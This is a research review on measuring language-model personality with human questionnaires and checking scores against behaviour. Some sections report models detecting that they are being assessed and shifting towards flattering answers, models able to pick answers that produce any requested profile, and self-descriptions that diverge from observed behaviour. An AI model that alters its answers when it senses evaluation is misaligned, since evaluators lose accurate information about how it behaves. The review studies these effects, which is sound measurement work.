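# Testing Personality in Language Models: Self-Report Questionnaires and Behavioural Validation

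## What personality tests measure and how they are checked

Researchers test a language model's personality by giving it a psychological questionnaire, usually one written for people, and treating its answers as a description of how it tends to behave. Most early studies did little or nothing to check whether that description was accurate.

Suppose a researcher asks a model how far it agrees with the statement "I see myself as someone who is cautious", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the model answers 5. In a new conversation, the same model plays the Columbia Card Task, a standard measure of risk-taking in people. It has to decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, some of which bring a reward and some a penalty, and it turns over nearly all of them. This example is hypothetical, but the statement and the task come from published work. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues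 (2026) give the statement as an example of a personality item in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) adapted the card game to text and gave it to twelve models in *The Personality Illusion*.

Real mismatches between self-report and behaviour also occur. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how guarded each model described itself as being with how guarded human readers found its replies. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, rated itself 0.32 standard deviations below the group average, while the readers rated it 1.92 standard deviations above. People also do worse on this kind of comparison than most readers would guess, which is useful context for interpreting the model's result.

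### Traits and questionnaire items

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across occasions and situations and differs between individuals. Recurrence separates traits from passing states, so someone who is nervous before one exam is not necessarily an anxious person. If every model apologised equally often, apologising would be a habit of language models in general rather than a trait, and a score for it would not distinguish one model from another.

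The standard scheme of human traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity, a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). It assumes that everyday language has words for the differences between people that they care about most. Psychologists had people rate themselves and others on large sets of these words, then used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. They repeatedly found the same five broad groups. Most research on the personality of language models uses this scheme.

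A Big Five questionnaire measures each trait with a set of short statements, called items. Respondents rate their agreement with each item, usually from 1 to 5, and the trait score is the average of these ratings. Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. For example, "I often act before I think" would be a reverse-keyed item for caution. On a 1-to-5 scale, the researcher subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6 before averaging, so a 5 becomes a 1.

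Reverse-keyed items guard against a habit of agreeing with every statement. If a respondent answers 5 on a 1-to-5 scale to both "I am cautious" and "I often act before I think", the second answer is reversed and scored as 1, so the average is 3. Without the reversed item, the same habit would have looked like extreme caution. A moderately cautious person also averages 3, so researchers have to look at the separate answers to detect the habit.

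Big Five items also deliberately leave out the situation. "I am cautious" does not mention cards, money or medical advice, because the trait should hold across all of them. This breadth helps describe a person but, as the human evidence shows, makes it harder to predict what they will do next.

### Four kinds of evidence

The personality psychologist David Funder sorts evidence about a trait into four kinds, one of which is answers to a questionnaire. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to AI systems.

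| Kind of evidence | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report (S-data) | Answers to a questionnaire about oneself | A model's answers to such a questionnaire |
| Informant report (I-data) | A rating by a friend or colleague | A rating by a person or another model that has read the model's conversations |
| Observed behaviour (B-data) | Choices in a laboratory task, recordings of daily life | Moves in a card game, actions in the record of a task |
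| Life outcomes (L-data) | Health, marriage, career | No settled counterpart |

The categories are less distinct for models than the table suggests. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of model text, and those people could be called either informants or coders of behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's choices in 3,200 written scenarios as behavioural data. In one of its four formats, the model reads about a situation and picks what it would do. This is more concrete than rating a statement about oneself, but it is still an answer about conduct, so it is closer to self-report than turning over cards is. In another format, the model carries out the task directly, which is clearly behaviour.

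### Reliability and validity

Researchers judge any of these measures on two properties. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when somebody repeats it or splits it into halves. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, write it as a share of variance:

reliability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance)

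Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between individuals, so a test on which everybody scores nearly the same has poor reliability even if its error is small.

One way to estimate reliability is to divide the items (or the ratings, or the rounds of a game) into two halves, score each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation r understates the reliability of the full measure, because each half is only half as long. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

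reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

It follows from the way variances add. Say each half contains a stable part with variance T and independent error with variance E, so that the halves correlate at r = T/(T + E). Adding the halves together doubles the stable part, and its variance goes up fourfold. The errors partly cancel, and their variance only doubles. The whole therefore has reliability 4T/(4T + 2E), which works out to 2r/(1 + r). If two halves correlate at .45, the full measure has a reliability of .62. Liu and colleagues report an average split-half correlation of .933 for their scenario profiles, and .963 after the correction. (The formula applied to .933 gives .965; both published figures are averages, which probably explains the difference.)

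Validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the trait it is named after. Predictive validity, one part of this, is how well the score predicts a separate outcome, such as what a model does in the card game.

A highly reliable test is not necessarily valid, and this is unusually easy to see with language models. A model might answer 5 to "I am cautious" in a thousand conversations because its training has fixed the way it describes itself, but that answer might be unrelated to how cautiously it plays cards. Contreras found a similar pattern with a questionnaire about typical model behaviours. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how closely the items of one scale correlate with each other, was .93 or higher on all five scales, but the average correlation between the scales and human ratings of the same models' behaviour was .09.

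Low reliability, on the other hand, does limit predictive validity. Random error in either score dilutes the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities is a ceiling on the correlation a study can expect to observe, because a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Contreras estimated a reliability of .62 for human ratings of how guarded the models are, so even a perfectly reliable questionnaire could not be expected to correlate with those ratings much above √(1 × .62), or about .79 (the paper prints .78).

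The formula also shows how much of a poor result noise can explain. The real questionnaire scale for guardedness had an alpha of .936, which lowers the ceiling to .76. A true correlation of .30 would then show up as about .23. Contreras observed −.14, and correcting for the unreliability of both measures moves it to −.18, further from a positive relation. Noise in the scores is therefore a poor explanation for this result. Chance, which the correction does not address, is a better explanation because the study had only 25 models and the confidence interval around −.14 runs from −.49 to +.16.

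### How well traits predict behaviour in people

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that traits are of limited use for predicting behaviour, because correlations between the two seemed to peak at about .30, which accounts for 9% of the variance. Critics of personality research began calling this figure the "personality coefficient", and many concluded that the situation must explain the rest of the variance.

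Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of Personality*, collect replies to the criticism that personality traits predict behaviour only weakly. Most effects in psychology, including those from experiments, fall between .10 and .40 when expressed as correlations, and values of .50 to .60 are rare. On the same scale, the effects of situations are about as large as those of traits. Small correlations can also matter when the outcome is serious. For example, the correlation between taking aspirin and having fewer heart attacks is about .03.

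Their own review looked at studies that measured traits first and then followed people over time, with death, divorce and occupational attainment as outcomes. Traits predicted these about as well as social class and intelligence did. Those two predictors can have small correlations with the outcomes. For mortality, the average was .02 for low socioeconomic status and .06 for low IQ. Even so, both are generally considered useful predictors.

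In his 1979 reply to Mischel, Seymour Epstein questioned how behaviour was measured. A single act is a very unreliable score because what somebody does on one occasion depends on many accidents. A later paper on *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* consistency reports his finding that, for several kinds of response, reliability rises as one averages over more occasions. The general Spearman-Brown formula, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k occasions, estimates the size of the effect. If behaviour on one occasion correlates at r = .20 with behaviour on another, the average over ten occasions has a reliability of .71. A perfectly reliable questionnaire with a true correlation of .60 with the underlying tendency would then correlate at only .27 with a single act, close to Mischel's limit, and at .51 with the ten-occasion average.

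Both men had a point. Traits predict a person's average behaviour far better than their behaviour on a single occasion, and averaging doesn't help someone who needs to predict a single occasion. Averaging also cannot create a relation where the true correlation is zero.

A researcher can easily have a language model play the card game several hundred times, so noise between occasions is a weaker explanation for a mismatch between questionnaire scores and behaviour in a model than in a person. But several hundred rounds of one game still test only one situation, and a trait has to show up in other games and outside games.

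Laboratory tasks have problems too. Dang and colleagues compared them with questionnaires that supposedly measure the same thing, covering self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlations ranged from 0 to .20, partly because the tasks have low reliability. Experimenters designed many of them to produce an effect in everybody. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everyone has more trouble naming red ink when it spells the word GREEN. The experiment produces this effect dependably, but people differ too little on it for the task to rank them well.

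Low reliability only partly explains why tasks and questionnaires correlate weakly. Some reliable tasks still correlate weakly with questionnaires, and correcting for unreliability does not always help. Dang and colleagues suggest that the two methods measure different things. A task puts people in one unusual, tightly structured situation and often asks for their best performance, while a questionnaire asks what they usually do in ordinary life. People high in narcissism or psychopathy do no worse than others on reliable tests of empathy but report much less empathy, presumably because they can read other people's feelings but seldom bother to.

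More recent human studies support this. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* exposed people to heights in virtual reality and found that self-reported sensation seeking did not correlate with sensation seeking in behaviour. This is about the closest human parallel to the cautious model in the card game. Behavioural tasks are not always the better measure, however. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, among pupils at low-income schools in France, a behavioural task predicted the relevant outcomes worse than questionnaires did, and the questionnaire filled in by teachers predicted them best. A mismatch between questionnaire and task therefore does not show which one is wrong.

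The highest human correlation in this literature is between intentions and behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which it is about .47, and they give .25 to .50 as the usual range. Questions about intentions come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which treats intention as the immediate precursor of action, and they name the act and its setting. For the card game, the item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Unsurprisingly, this predicts card-flipping better than "I am cautious" does.

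Researchers who test language models cite correlations of 0 to .20, about .30 and about .47 as the human standard, but these come from different kinds of comparison. The range from 0 to .20 compares a questionnaire with a laboratory task that nominally measures the same thing. Mischel's .30 was a rough upper limit for broad traits and behaviour, though Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual limit for traits and specific behaviours lower, at about .20. The .47 compares a stated plan for one act with that act. A Big Five score compared with behaviour in one card game should be judged against the low figures, because .47 would be a stricter standard than psychologists apply to people.

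All of these are also correlations across people, with one score per person on each measure. The nearest equivalent for language models is a correlation across different models, but few models are available. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models at the usual statistical power of 80%. By the same kind of calculation, a correlation of .20 would take about 190. A study of 25 models cannot distinguish a link between trait and task as strong as the one in humans from no link, so a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that models differ from people.

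### Language models as test-takers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the software around it picks one. When a setting called temperature is low, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often.

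Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the two stages of training a language model in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Further training on human examples and feedback teaches it to follow instructions and suit human preferences, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Nearly all public chatbots are instruction-tuned, and so are most of the models in personality studies.

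A prompt is the text a user gives the model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role or rules. Any text the model receives can affect its answer, including a system prompt unrelated to personality, so Han and colleagues asked each model every questionnaire item 27 times, three times with each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

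System prompts and sampling settings make the concepts used in human testing harder to apply to models. A person has one personality to test, but a researcher testing a model has to decide whether the "individual" is the model alone or the model with a particular system prompt. Repeatability is also harder to interpret. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the same item in the same prompt should get the same answer every time, so perfect repeatability is not evidence of a trait. Contreras allowed the answers to vary by asking each item 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, in a fresh conversation each time. Even then, a steady score may not mean what it would in a person. That depends on measurement invariance, which requires the items to relate to the trait in the same way in models and people.

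## How questionnaires are given to language models

Researchers give a language model a personality questionnaire by turning a form written for people into a series of prompts, then converting the model's output into trait scores. Several choices in this process make little difference for human respondents but can change a model's score a great deal.

### From questionnaire to trait score

The researcher first chooses an inventory, a questionnaire that measures one or more traits. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) lists three inventories designed for humans that earlier studies had given to models. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, and the IPIP-NEO, from the public International Personality Item Pool, has 300. The Short Dark Triad has 27 and measures narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating approach to other people).

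Next, the researcher wraps each item in a prompt. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, gives a typical example. The model must answer with a single letter to show how far it agrees with a statement that starts "I am someone who". The item completes the statement ("is inventive, finds clever ways to do things"), and five options follow, from A (disagree strongly) to E (agree strongly). The researcher also decides whether the model sees one item per conversation, a batch of items, or the whole questionnaire with its own earlier answers still in view.

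Researchers either let the model write a letter or number, or look at the probabilities it assigns to the five possible answers. If these are .05, .05, .10, .60 and .20 for A to E, the most likely answer is D, which scores 4, while the average weighted by probability is 3.85. Probabilities always yield a score, whereas a model that writes freely may decline to answer. Sühr and colleagues recorded such refusals as "neutral", or 3, so a model that often refuses will look moderate.

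The researcher then reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items, averages the scores for each trait and compares the result with human norms. If people average 3.5 on a trait with a standard deviation of 0.7, a model that scores 4.2 is one standard deviation above the human average. This comparison assumes that 4.2 means the same thing for a model as for a person.

Many early studies used a short inventory, one prompt wording and one order of options, asked each item only a few times, and did not compare the scores with anything outside the questionnaire. One odd answer affects a trait score more when the inventory is short. Changing one answer from 1 to 5 moves the score by 0.44 on the BFI, which has about nine items per trait, and by 0.07 on the IPIP-NEO, which has 60.

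Repeating the same prompt is a limited check of whether a model's answers are stable. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1.0, and it answered 18 of the items the same way every time. Even those answers might have changed if the prompt had been worded differently.

### Prompt wording and option order

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took their prompts from three published studies, each of which had used a single prompt. The first prompt has lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The second has numbered options, with 1 meaning "very much like me". The third asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree) without listing options. They gave the 300 IPIP items to ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with each prompt, then repeated this with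 the options or the scale reversed. The temperature was close to zero, so random sampling had almost no effect.

ChatGPT's average scores were:

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
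| Numbered, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Number only | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Number only, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

ChatGPT looks very extraverted with the first prompt and slightly introverted with the third. The five traits also rise and fall together, including neuroticism, which normally goes with lower scores on the others. A prompt that pushes all the ratings up or down explains this better than a change in personality does.

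The last two rows of the table are ambiguous because they are almost mirror images around the midpoint of 3 (2.57 and 3.60 for openness, for example). This could mean that ChatGPT gave the same numbers regardless of which end of the scale meant agreement, or that it answered consistently and the researchers didn't recode the numbers after reversing the scale. The differences between the lettered and numbered prompts don't have this ambiguity.

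Gupta and colleagues ran 30 significance tests per model, comparing the prompts in pairs on each trait. The differences were significant in 29 tests for ChatGPT, and in 19, 26 and 24 for the Llama 2 models with 70, 13 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. According to their description of the statistics, half of these tests compare only the three prompts that list the options in reverse, although they present that half as tests of option order. Evidence about order comes instead from a fuller set of comparisons for ChatGPT, in which almost every pair of the six prompts differed significantly.

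The three prompts may not be quite equivalent, since rating how accurate a statement is differs a little from rating how much a described person is like you. But three groups of researchers each considered their version a suitable way to give the test, and the human studies that Gupta and colleagues cite found that reversing the options didn't change people's scores.

A self-report questionnaire has no answer key, so a researcher can't tell from the scores alone which wording is best. They could keep the wording whose scores best predict behaviour, as long as they then confirmed the result on new data.

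Averages can also hide a change in how a model answers. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reversed the options for GPT-2 XL, a small early model from OpenAI. Its openness score only moved from 3.30 to 2.95, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 1.63 to 0.47. The answers had been spread widely over the scale and were now mostly near the middle, and both patterns averaged about 3.

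### Agreeing regardless of content

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with every statement. If a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to all ten items of an extraversion questionnaire, its average score is 4 when agreement always counts towards extraversion. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, the answers to those items count as 2 and the average drops to 3.

A score of 3 also resembles a typical human score. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample in which the average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that ignores the content of the items can therefore score close to the human average, so a human-like profile is weak evidence that the model has a personality at all.

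Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured acquiescence directly. They reversed the answers to the reverse-keyed items as usual and calculated:

agree bias = average score on ordinary items − average score on reverse-keyed items

A respondent who answers consistently should get about 0. The model that always answers 4 gets 4 − 2 = 2, and one that always answers 5 gets 4. On a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, about a million people who had taken it online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, a higher bias than 89% of the people had, which is unusual but still within the human range. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both got about 1.5, the same as a model that answers 3.75 to every item, and both differed significantly from the human sample.

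Sühr and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. All three models had been trained on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

Balanced scales correct for mild acquiescence. If a model's real position is 4 but it adds half a point of agreement to every answer, it averages 4.5 on ordinary items and 3.5 on reverse-keyed items after reversal, so the overall average is still 4. The correction doesn't work when the model responds only to the format, because there is no real position to recover.

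### Socially desirable answers

People often describe themselves as better than they are, and most Big Five traits have an end that people prefer. Reverse-keyed items don't reliably detect this. On a five-point scale, a respondent who wants to look careful will answer 5 to "I am cautious" and 1 to "I often act before I think". These answers are consistent with each other, and once the second is reversed, they average 5, the highest possible score.

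Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to see this bias in models. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches and varied the number of items per prompt, starting a new conversation for each batch. If the answers described a stable trait, the batch size shouldn't matter. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

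| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait shifted in the direction that people prefer, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift that large would take a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top 12%. The other models' scores shifted the same way when the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, by an average of 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

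Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs that somebody is assessing their personality. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did so 55% and 45% of the time, and they generally showed less bias. This is only a correlation, and longer batches might change the answers for other reasons, such as each answer influencing the next. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answer to a single item about as much as asking five items at once did. A single item has no earlier answers to influence it, so this result supports their explanation.

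They also ruled out acquiescence as the whole cause. They reversed every item, which would have moved GPT-4's scores towards the undesirable end if the model were merely agreeing more in longer batches. The scores still moved towards the desirable end, though only by 0.54 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

High reliability doesn't rule out this bias. Cronbach's alpha was above .8 for each trait, because a model that consistently chooses the flattering answer gives answers that are consistent with each other.

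### Items in the training data

Personality inventories and their scoring instructions are widely available online, so models have probably seen both in training. AI researchers call this contamination. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured it in 21 models using four questionnaires, including the BFI, in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*.

To test whether models remembered the items, researchers gave each model the name of a questionnaire and an item number and asked for the exact wording. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the real item, where 1 means identical. As a baseline, they also compared each item with a short definition of the trait it measures. The definitions averaged 0.32 and the models averaged 0.31, so a typical model did no better than someone who knows the trait but has never seen the item. GPT-5 did much better,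 scoring 0.67 on the BFI. When the researchers hid the most important word in each BFI item, GPT-5 filled in 84% of the words correctly, compared with an average of 34% for all the models.

The models were almost perfect at naming the trait an item measures, scoring .94 on an accuracy index called F1. Guessing on the BFI would give about .20. But this is weak evidence of memorisation, since anyone who understands English can work out that an item about being talkative measures extraversion.

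The researchers also asked the models to pick the answer that would produce a given score. On the BFI, GPT-5 made no errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by 0.46 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers. A model that can do this could produce any profile, but people can fake a personality test too. The experiment does not show that models' knowledge of the test changes their answers when nobody asks for a particular score.

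Salecha and colleagues provide more direct evidence that ordinary answers change, and they found a similar bias with paraphrased items. Paraphrasing may therefore stop a model from reciting the items but not from recognising a personality test.

The experiments on wording, acquiescence and social desirability used models from early 2024 or before, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold for newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Trends among the older models don't show what to expect either, because GPT-4 had less acquiescence than GPT-3.5 but more social desirability bias. The contamination results do cover newer models, and GPT-5 showed the clearest memorisation of the items. Anyone who gives a questionnaire to a current model should rerun the other checks, which takes only a few thousand short prompts.

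### Measurement invariance

Removing these biases wouldn't be enough to establish measurement invariance. Psychologists usually model the answer to an item like this:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, which usually stands for the average. Invariance requires people and models with the same trait level to have the same distribution of answers to each item. If an item's intercept were half a point higher for models, they would score half a point higher on that item than people with the same trait level, and comparing them with human norms would be misleading.

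The position paper by Sühr and colleagues gives the example of an item about being inventive, which is meant to measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, its standardised loading on openness was .60, so someone one standard deviation more open than average is expected to answer .60 standard deviations higher. Openness explains .60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. The loadings on the other four traits were between −.03 and .22. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading on openness was .25, so openness explains about 6% of the variation, and the loading on neuroticism was almost as large, at .24. These figures suggest that the item measures openness poorly in GPT-4.

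A weakness of this comparison is that a hundred people differ in how open they are, while a hundred runs of the same model with the same prompts differ mainly because of random sampling. If GPT-4's openness didn't vary from run to run, even a good item would have a low loading. One person who filled in the questionnaire a hundred times probably wouldn't reproduce the human loadings either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

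Their 2023 study created more variation by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a hundred short descriptions of fictional people to imitate, with details such as "I love to hike". When humans answer the questionnaire, the BFI-2, the items form five distinct groups, one for each trait, but none of the language models reproduced this pattern. The researchers tested how well a five-trait statistical model fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is perfect and .95 or more is acceptable. GPT-4 reached .58 at best, GPT-3.5 .36 and Llama 2 .32.

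Human answers to a similar questionnaire didn't fit perfectly either, reaching only .71. When the researchers looked at each trait separately, GPT-4 fit about as well as people (.78 and .79). A more detailed statistical model, with a separate factor for acquiescence, had a roughly acceptable fit to the human data but produced no solution for any of the language models' data. The evidence against a human trait structure is therefore strong for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but less clear-cut for GPT-4.

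The study also shows that a high alpha is easy to misread. Alpha estimates reliability only if the items share one underlying trait, and items can correlate for other reasons. In one setting, Llama 2 had an average alpha of .94, but the fit of a single-trait model was only .49.

From results like these, Sühr and colleagues conclude in the position paper that researchers should stop interpreting models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare this practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They want researchers to develop tests for AI systems instead, starting from the ways models actually differ.

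This is a good argument against comparing models with human norms or assuming that "neuroticism" means the same thing in models as in people. But a questionnaire that fails the test of invariance could still predict which models take more risks, and researchers can only find out whether it does by measuring behaviour.

### The case for using questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the best case for giving language models questionnaires designed for humans, largely because they avoided most of the simplifications described above. Their preprint, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, appeared in 2023, and a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in 2025. The figures here are from the preprint.

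The researchers gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 other questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression, mood and creativity. They combined five ways of introducing an item, five ways of presenting the answer scale and 50 short descriptions of a person, such as "I like to remodel homes". This gave 1,250 versions of each of the 419 items, or 523,750 answers per model. Each item had its own prompt, so earlier items couldn't affect the answer, and the researchers recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

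They then checked three things besides reliability:

- **Convergent validity:** whether a trait score on the IPIP-NEO correlates with the score for the same trait on the BFI.
- **Discriminant validity:** whether that correlation is clearly higher than the correlations with other traits.
- **Criterion validity:** whether trait scores correlate with the related questionnaires as they do in people.

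The larger instruction-tuned models did well. Scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at an average of .90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model. This was higher than the average correlation with other traits by .48 for GPT-4o and .51 for Flan-PaLM 540B. In the criterion tests, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at .74 with its self-ratings of how much it valued achievement. Base models failed almost every test, and their correlations between the two inventories were around zero.

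These results rule out random answering by the larger models, and they are hard to explain by a single bias. If a model only varied in how flattering its answers were, different traits would correlate about as strongly as the same trait measured twice. Different traits do still correlate considerably, at an average of .39 for Flan-PaLM 540B (.90 minus .51). Some of that could come from the prompts, because each version used the same wording for both inventories, and a wording that raises every score would make all of them correlate.

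All of these correlations were calculated over 1,250 prompts to the same model. Gupta and colleagues object that this is like asking one person to pretend to be many people and using the answers to validate the test. The objection is fair for claims about a model's own personality, but it doesn't apply when the researcher wants to measure whether a model can imitate different people consistently.

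The criterion tests are also limited because they are questionnaires too. In people, low agreeableness is associated with aggression. When a model's agreeableness score correlates with its score on an aggression questionnaire, two of its self-descriptions agree, but nobody has observed whether it behaves aggressively. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the good results come from the same mechanisms that help models follow instructions and understand language. A model that understands the words will describe an agreeable person as unaggressive, regardless of how it behaves.

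The study comes closest to testing behaviour in a writing task. The researchers first wrote prompts that set each Big Five trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models given these prompts, the requested level and the questionnaire score correlated at .80 or higher on average. Four models, including GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, then wrote social media posts. Each model wrote 25 posts for every combination of 45 trait settings and 50 personal descriptions, or 56,250 in total. The researchers report that the personality they had set also showed in the posts, and they rate the result as excellent for all four models.

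Writing a post is a narrow kind of behaviour. A model can write a reckless-sounding post and still play a card game cautiously.

The bigger problem is that the prompt sets the trait. If a researcher tells a model to be extremely talkative, it will probably both agree that it is talkative and write a chatty post. The two measures then correlate because both result from the same instruction, which is little evidence that the model's usual answers predict its usual behaviour. The instructions also range from one extreme of a trait to the other. Models without such instructions probably differ much less, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

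*‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, quotes Serapio-García as saying the method can test how well an AI evaluation "can predict behaviour in the real world". The posts support a more limited claim, that some models can carry a requested personality from a questionnaire into their writing. Testing the broader claim would require giving models the questionnaire without assigning them a personality, then recording what they do in tasks that don't mention the trait.

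## Testing reported traits against behaviour

Han and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *The Personality Illusion*, a preprint from September 2025 that is also on the list of papers for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They objected that earlier research relied on simplified self-reports and rule-of-thumb prompts, and that hardly anybody had compared the results with behaviour. They first looked at where a model's questionnaire profile comes from, then at whether it predicts what the model does. (In a third experiment, persona prompts changed self-reports far more than behaviour.)

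### How instruction tuning changes self-reports

The researchers tested six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, along with the instruction-tuned version of each. They gave every model the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and working towards goals. Each model answered every item 27 times. The three system prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". Prompts for the base models ended with "My rating is" so that the model would supply a number.

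A logistic regression then used the trait scores to estimate the odds that a set of answers came from a tuned model. An increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplied those odds by about 4.4 (a coefficient of 1.48). The same increase in agreeableness roughly doubled the odds, and in neuroticism it cut them to less than a third. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. The paper also treats the openness coefficient as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between tuned and base models, but a logistic coefficient doesn't measure the distance between two groups, so the directions of these effects are safer to quote than their sizes.

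Tuned models' scores also varied significantly less on every trait except agreeableness, but it is unclear how much less. The reported fall in variability is 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation in the paper's introduction, but 60 to 66% in a figure caption. Two successive versions of the preprint contain both sets of numbers. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median, while the introduction doesn't name its measure. The numbers could both be right if they measure spread differently.

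The third change was in how the traits relate to each other. In tuned models, self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism, which is close to the human pattern. In base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significantly linked to self-regulation. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning consolidates a personality profile.

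A questionnaire alone can't show whether a model has a consolidated personality or only a consistent way of answering questionnaires. A base model may spread its answers widely just because it isn't following the instruction, since many digits could plausibly follow "My rating is" in an ordinary document. The links between traits could come from social desirability. If a tuned model gives more flattering answers in some runs than in others, its scores for self-regulation and four of the Big Five will rise together while neuroticism falls. In their plain-language summary for ICML, Han and colleagues describe the self-descriptions of tuned models as "more socially desirable".

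### Four tasks and five scores

To compare reported traits with behaviour, the researchers kept the six small tuned models and added six large ones: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They adapted four psychology tasks to text and again ran each task under 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and repetition.

| Task | What the model does | Score |
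|---|---|---|
| Columbia Card Task | Says how many of 32 cards it would turn over | Number of cards; more means more risk |
| Word association | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | −1 to 1; 0 means no preference |
| Confidence | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then sees the answer and rates it again | Confidence minus accuracy; agreement between the two ratings |
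| Conformity | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after a user has taken the opposite side | Percentage of answers that change |

In the card task, the prompt states how many cards are good and bad and what each is worth. The game ends at the first bad card, and the model's goal is to get as many points as possible. The model states in advance how many cards to turn over and never sees one revealed.

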